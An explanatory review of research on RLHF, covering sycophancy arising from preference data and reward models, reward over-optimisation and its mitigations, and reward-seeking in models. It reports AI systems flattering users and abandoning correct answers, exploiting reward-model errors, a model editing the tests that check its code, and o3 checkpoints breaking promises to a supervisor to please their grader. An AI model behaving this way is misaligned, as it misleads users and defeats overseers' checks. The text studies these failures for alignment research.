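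"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71% of raters' choices on unseen pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held fixed, a single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

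At β = 0.1, even a 56% preference for agreement would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by 11.

This regression can distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a correct claim only as well as GPT-4 can judge what is true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI judge assess the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives the margin in percentage points for three kinds of claim.

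| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users whose claims are valid. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its voters favoured agreement even more when the moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained on justified agreement can learn to associate reward with agreement in general.

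### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out when such choices give agreement a higher average reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Their statistic, B, is the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing answer, over mixed pairs drawn from the reference model:

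B = average of log[P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins)]

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in a pair equal its reward minus the correcting answer's reward. With unlimited data, B is the average of these differences, so it equals the reward gap, the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive B then means a sufficiently weak tilt makes agreement more common.

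Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose 90% of them beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary ones and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so B is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for any win rate below 100%.

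In this example, however, B is a poor guide to ordinary training. Even a fairly weak tilt makes the absurd answers rare, and the agreeing answers that remain have higher rewards than the corrections. Agreement becomes less common if k is below about 0.1 (β above 10) and more common at any stronger tilt.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and then the gap can be smaller than B or even have the opposite sign. Shapira and colleagues bound the difference:

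reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting which response wins a mixed pair, and all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.02, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. That corresponds to raters choosing agreement in 56% of mixed pairs, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. An average prediction error of two percentage points could therefore remove the guarantee.

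Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer the answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison was lopsided, because the correction gave no explanation, while the sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, though on the hardest misconceptions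 they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

Shapira and colleagues ran a more balanced test on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user disputes the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, which three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the share was similar across reward models. On most prompts, then, the reward favoured the correction. (Fein and colleagues' newer reward models sided with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 58% of cases, on a different test.)

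The language model wrote one set of answers under a system prompt to support the user's stance and not admit that the stance could be wrong, and the other under a prompt to put factual accuracy first. The two sets may therefore also differ in length, warmth or confidence, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, and these differences may account for some of the gap. Without such a prompt, the reference model might rarely agree so emphatically, in which case a positive gap would have little effect under a moderate tilt.

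### Does optimisation make agreement more common?

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced the tendency to change an answer to suit the user's belief and the tendency to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated such mistakes more often and increasingly tailored its feedback to whether the user liked the work. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had contributed.

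*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also compares Claude 2's reward model with an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth. A model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and each scorer selected the best one. About 75% of the answers selected by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer. So even if sycophancy falls during training, the reward model can be responsible for some of what remains, because a better one would have removed more.

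Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction in which sycophancy changes. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. They also found that a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from. Both models come from another project, so the reward behind the increase may differ from the three Shapira and colleagues measured.

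Sycophancy can increase overall even when the reward favours corrections on most prompts, because a strong tilt shifts the model's answers to each prompt towards whichever kind gets more reward. Suppose agreement gets 0.5 more reward than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the rest. At β = 0.1, if a model starts by agreeing 10% of the time on every prompt, its overall agreement rate rises to 33%. If it starts at 60%, the rate falls to 35%.

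Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the third link in a controlled experiment. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two scoring guides for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each guide, using an AI judge to apply it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on its opposite.

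Only the scoring guide differed within each pair, so the reward must have caused the difference. The difference is modest, though, given that the researchers had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

### A penalty that blocks the increase

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. Suppose we subtract λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. This multiplies the weight of those answers by exp(−λ/β), so the tilt now gives

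odds of agreement after = odds before × exp(−λ/β) × M₁ / M₀

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. The odds stay the same if the last two factors cancel, which requires

λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀)

If M₁ is smaller than M₀, agreement would become less common even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum.

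If every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty can also be positive when the two groups have the same average reward, because the tilt favours the group whose rewards vary more.

The penalty keeps agreement at its starting rate, so if the reference model endorses half of its users' false beliefs, the trained model would too. Applying the penalty also requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing which prompts contain a false belief. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing.

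Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This would hold average sycophancy steady, but sycophancy could still rise on some questions and fall on others. They didn't train a model with either penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

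### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

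On this account, one reward discouraged sycophancy and another encouraged it, so the result depended on their weights. As an invented example, suppose agreeing with a false belief scores 0.4 lower than correcting it under the primary reward and 0.6 higher under the user-feedback reward. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the combined gap is −0.2, and at β = 0.1 training divides the odds of agreement by 7.4. At 50% the gap is +0.1, and training multiplies the odds by 2.7, even though neither reward has changed.

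OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback reward, so its account doesn't show how much that reward mattered. Memory is a plausible contributor because it can affect answers without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

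Users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like the update, and it generally did well on standard evaluations, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. Each test presents a short moral story, such as someone replacing the chocolate chips in a friend's cookies with peanuts although the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees, questions the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model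 gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure sycophancy by how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after disagreement or questioning than after the neutral remark.

The neutral remark is an important control because early checkpoints often change their verdict even when the user expresses no opinion. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B changed its verdict after a neutral remark 46% of the time. An opposing opinion raised that rate by 24 percentage points. The increase grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, when instruction examples entered the pretraining data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded to pressure at its first public checkpoint, while Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT.

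Most of these models, therefore, already yielded before any preference training. The median change from the base model to the released one was 11 points, and it could go in either direction. Olmo 3 7B became less prone to yielding in its Instruct version and more prone in its Think version.

This test counts giving up a wrong verdict as well as a right one, so it measures yielding in general, not just sycophancy. It may also matter that the test supplies the first answer. According to Huang and Cai's summary, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when the user merely challenged them, whereas post-trained models did give them up.

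*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared training stages on three established tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues back. The second measures how often the model shares the user's opinion on a disputed question, where 50% is neutral. The third measures social sycophancy, such as excessive validation when someone asks for advice.

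| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
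| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues stress that the SFT models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. On the opinion test, this comparison somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because chance agreement alone gives a score of 50%. Counting only the score above 50%, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83% of what it had after preference training. Even so, the large increases in social sycophancy came before preference training.

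Here too, SFT may have passed on the effects of an earlier reward. Yang and colleagues note that much of the SFT data for these models came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. The table therefore shows the stage at which an open model becomes sycophantic, but it can't rule out that the sycophancy began with another model's reward.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

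Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training. They challenged correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 11 replies such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. On the similar test by Yang and colleagues, DPO added only 3.3 points. That test used longer arguments, some with citations, and the SFT model already gave way to them 60% of the time, so it may be less sensitive to changes in how a model reacts to mild pressure.

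The increase didn't come from a preference for agreement in the data. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Almost none of the conversations included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a mistaken user.

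Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

r(y) = log[P(y under the larger model) / P(y under the smaller model)]

because this log-ratio shows which of the two models probably wrote an answer. It rewards whatever is more typical of the larger model, including habits that the training pairs never display. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so an implied reward of this form favours giving in.

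To test this, Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on these pairs alone, then repeated the training with the labels swapped. The model gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones. Across 15 pairings of answer-writing models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect depended on the contrast with the rejected answers.

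This is still reward bias, since DPO's implied reward favours yielding, but it arises without the first link. Removing comparisons in which raters chose a sycophantic answer wouldn't help, because there are hardly any. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but it didn't fall. They suggest using models that are about equally sycophantic to write the answers.

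### What survives of the explanation

A model's average sycophancy can hide large changes in which prompts make it sycophantic. Huang and Cai also recorded how much pressure affected each model on each of 240 moral stories, then tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicted this pattern in the released model. Their score is 0 if the earlier pattern adds nothing to a prediction based on the checkpoint's answers without pressure, and 1 if it removes all of that prediction's remaining error. Across six released models, the base model scored at most 0.15, another model trained from the same base scored at most 0.44, and the released model's own DPO checkpoint scored 0.85 to 0.98.

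DPO scores high partly because it comes near the end of training, so the change from SFT to DPO is more informative than the score alone. On a version of the score that covers all types of pressure, Olmo 3 7B Instruct went from 0.53 after SFT to 0.92 after DPO, while the Think version was already at 0.89 after SFT and reached 0.91. Preference training therefore had a large effect on which questions the Instruct model yields on, but little effect on which ones the Think model does. There are exceptions, such as Olmo 2 32B, which acquired most of its pattern of yielding during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

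These results count against the idea that RLHF creates sycophancy in a model that had none. They are compatible with the narrower claim that a reward makes a model more sycophantic on questions where agreement scores higher. As in the example with 35% of prompts, such a reward can raise or lower average sycophancy while changing which questions are affected. The best-of-N results, the paired scoring guides and the reversed labels are direct evidence that how a reward scores agreement can change how often a model agrees. But the reversed labels also show that a reward can score agreement higher for reasons other than raters liking it.

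Huang and Cai didn't measure rewards, so we don't know whether a model came to yield more on the questions where its reward favoured yielding. Researchers could check this with an open model by scoring agreeing and correcting answers to each question with the reward used in its training, then comparing the gap between the scores with the change in how often the model yields from its SFT checkpoint to the end of training. If the gaps don't predict the changes, a habit learned on other prompts and spread through shared weights would be a more likely cause than the reward on those questions.

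## When does more optimisation make answers worse?

A reward that gives flattery a higher score than correction can harm answers from the first update. Other rewards improve answers at first and then make them worse. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the learned reward after true quality has begun to fall.

Reward bias and over-optimisation can each occur without the other. Suppose readers find answers with lists as good as answers without them, but the reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.5. The bonus changes the output from the start of training, and at β = 0.1 it raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 97%, but quality never falls. Over-optimisation can come from a few wrongly scored answers that have no feature in common.

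### A worked example

Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are poor, with a true value of 0, and 49% are good, with a true value of 1. The remaining 1% are gaming answers, which exploit an error in the reward model. Their true value is −1, but their learned reward is 2. The learned rewards for poor and good answers match their true values.

| k | Poor | Good | Gaming | Average learned reward | Average true value |
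|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 76% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3% | 68% | 28% | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 25% | 75% | 1.75 | −0.50 |

The learned reward rises throughout, but true value peaks at about k = 1.5 and drops below its starting level at about k = 2.8. The reward model appears accurate on the reference model's own answers, where it correctly orders 96% of the pairs with different true values.

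Like a feature's frequency, true value changes with k at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy. At k = 0 the covariance is 0.23, because the main difference is between poor and good answers, which the reward model ranks correctly. The covariance falls to zero where true value peaks. By k = 3 it is −0.38, because few poor answers remain and the main difference is between good answers and gaming answers. The reward model scores the gaming answers higher, even though they are worse.

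The same thing can happen when the reward model's errors average out. Suppose half of the answers are good and half are poor, and every good answer correctly gets a reward of 1. Poor answers should get 0, but 1% of them get 3 and the rest get about −0.03, so the average error is zero in both groups. The share of good answers rises from 50% to 71% at k = 1.5, then falls to 20% at k = 3. If the overrated answers have nothing else in common, a test for bias towards a particular feature won't find them.

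### The gold-reward experiments

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

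The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how strongly the gain reverses. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, puts that peak at an N of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to N = 60,000.

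Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

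Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the initial model than best-of-N did to reach the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A change of style that the reward ignores increases divergence without affecting either score.

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways in which a proxy can mislead. The simplest is noise. If the proxy's errors are independent of true quality and both follow normal distributions, then

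gain in true quality = gain in proxy score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variances. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is then real. Such noise makes the improvement smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it can't make true quality fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mostly to optimisation producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The proxy may also reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, which the paper expects to act much like noise. A capable enough policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately.

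The experiments use the gold model in place of human labellers, so they can't detect the labellers' own biases. If the gold model scores lists too highly, a good proxy learns to do the same, and both scores rise as answers use more lists. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this additional source of over-optimisation, the gap between labels and what people actually want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

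Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, based on a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed and the comparisons show which answers are best:

largest attainable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

When the limit on KL divergence, K, is small, the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation mainly exploits the proxy's errors. Doubling M raises log M by only 0.69, so it justifies little extra divergence.

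The paper tests the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. However, log M explains 99.0%, too close to √log M to show which is right. √log M fits better for the two larger proxies. The trend persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. These results come from reweighting or selecting sampled answers, and the paper leaves trained policies and human labels to later work.

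### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet too much optimisation can still make its answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models diverged further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve fairly well. With a weak penalty (low β), models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

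The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Performance declined less with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Length was only part of the problem, because correcting for it changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the decline remained and may have got worse.

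Rafailov and colleagues blame the fact that preference data doesn't fully determine the policy. Their example is a prompt with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the log-ratios of those two answers are equal. If both started with the same probability, a policy that splits its output evenly between them achieves this, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which no rater has seen, and splits the rest evenly. We saw earlier that DPO recovers the tilt if there are enough labels for each pair, but real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the loss leaves the probability of most text undetermined.

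Over-optimisation is hard to notice during training. For DPO, how accurately the policy's implied reward ordered the preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, so a developer who watched only the training statistics wouldn't see when the win rate peaked.

### When a KL penalty isn't enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Extreme scores are then common enough that a policy can produce a few of them with almost no increase in the KL penalty.

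Suppose the share of the reference model's answers with a reward above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. If a new policy raises that share to 0.1% and otherwise matches the reference model, its average reward is more than 1 higher, and its divergence from the reference model is about 0.013. If it instead raises the share of answers scoring above a million to one in a million, the average reward is still more than 1 higher, but the divergence is about 0.00003. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, any policy would need a divergence of at least 0.5 to raise the average reward by 1.

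In both heavy-tailed cases, nearly all the answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly improves even though the learned reward increases. The tilt formula also fails, because the reference model's average of exp(k × r) is infinite for every positive k. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues suggest preventing the problem by capping the reward or using one with lighter tails.

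One test for heavy tails in existing reward models used Starling 7B. Its scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence with a reward about 1.9 above average, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Using the sequence in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and produce a divergence of 13 from the chat model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails.

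Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. The most plausible explanation is that errors aren't independent of quality, because the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. The gaming answers in the worked example have both large errors and low quality. Their rewards are bounded, so over-optimisation can happen without a heavy tail.

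### Finding the peak at inference time

A developer can also over-optimise a model without training it, by sampling too many answers and choosing the one the reward model scores highest (best-of-N). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They propose hedging, which means following the proxy reward less closely than best-of-N does.

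Soft best-of-N, a hedged method, draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × r). At λ = 0 every drawn answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson, another hedged method, draws a random number of answers each time and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has a single setting to adjust and approximates the exponential tilt very closely, at least after the proxy scores are transformed to spread evenly between 0 and 1.

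Khalaf and colleagues choose the setting by scoring a sample of answers with both the proxy and a more trusted measure, such as a stronger reward model. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, then searches for the point where more optimisation stops helping. For soft best-of-N, the covariance between the proxy and the trusted measure is zero at that point, as it is at the peak of the worked example.

One test used a proxy whose scores were false for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test with small trained reward models, hedging avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

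Average quality under best-of-N can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, it changes direction at most once. Suppose an answer is good only if the proxy ranks it between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N then picks a good answer 72% of the time at N = 22, 30% at N = 230 and 95% at N = 3,000. Their claim does hold when true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, an algorithm that searches for a turning point may find the wrong one, so it is safer to use the calibration sample to plot the whole curve of average quality against N.

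Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting, which raises the reference probabilities to a power α:

new probability ∝ reference(y)^α × exp(k × r(y))

An α above 1 favours answers that the reference model already finds likely, and an α below 1 spreads the distribution out. A reward's preference for familiar text has the effect of raising α, so setting α below 1 could offset it. The method can also combine several language models and reward models, each with its own weight, and a reward model that tends to be wrong can get a negative weight. Wang and colleagues fit the weights to a small sample with known correct answers. In tests on science questions with images and on school mathematics, this made the results more robust to reward errors while preserving performance.

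All these methods need some information about true quality that the proxy doesn't provide. If the calibration scores come from a judge that also overvalues lists, a setting that produces more lists can score higher even when its answers are no better.

### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A stronger KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but doesn't correct them. In the worked example, a policy that wrote only good answers would get an average true value of 1. The best choice of β gives 0.69, and no choice reaches 1, because the tilt always favours gaming answers over good ones. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, the list bonus still raises the share of lists from 20% to 40%.

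When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. With either a penalty or early stopping, the developer needs a separate measure of quality to find the peak, because the learned reward doesn't show where it is.

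Collecting new comparisons during training can correct some errors, because the new labels cover the answers the policy now writes. If a developer divides a run into m equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted extra gain under Gao and colleagues' formula is b × d × log m. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which they didn't test. New comparisons won't correct a preference that the raters still have.

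Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models score an answer whose true value is −1, and one of them mistakenly gives it a 2 while the other four are correct. The average is −0.4, so the answer no longer scores well. If all five make the same mistake, the average is still 2.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found in practice that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. But even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate over-optimisation, because in some cases all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. As an ensemble grows, its independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the optimum for the members' average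 reward, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

Wang and colleagues calculate how much partly correlated errors reduce an ensemble's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, assuming the errors are normally distributed. If a single model is right 84% of the time, four equally good models with independent errors are right 98% of the time when combined. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four together are right 90% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 92%. A developer who wants a better ensemble should therefore look for reward models with different data and different base models, not just more copies. Even these could share a bias if their raters have the same habits.

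### Seeking the grader's approval

All of this can happen without the policy having any information about the reward. A tilted policy writes more lists because training made lists more probable, so it goes on writing them if the developer changes the reward model but does no further training. A policy that had learned to infer what its grader rewards might switch to prose when told of the change.

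Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish it from good intentions when the grader rewards what the developers want.

To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', the researchers fine-tune two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how a model responds. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the difference between them, measured in log-odds, shows whose preference the model follows.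 Telling a model directly what its grader wants would be less reliable, because the model might recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The differences between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

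One test forces the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty under that belief is not very reassuring, because it depended on what the model believed would earn reward.

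Training that rewards cheating also had a large effect. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks in which it learned to edit the tests meant to check its work. On short coding tasks, behaviour shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general.

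Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The o3 results come from a single run, and the increase was weaker on some tasks. The documents in that run describe a grader that checks code automatically, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so the run isn't evidence about classic RLHF.

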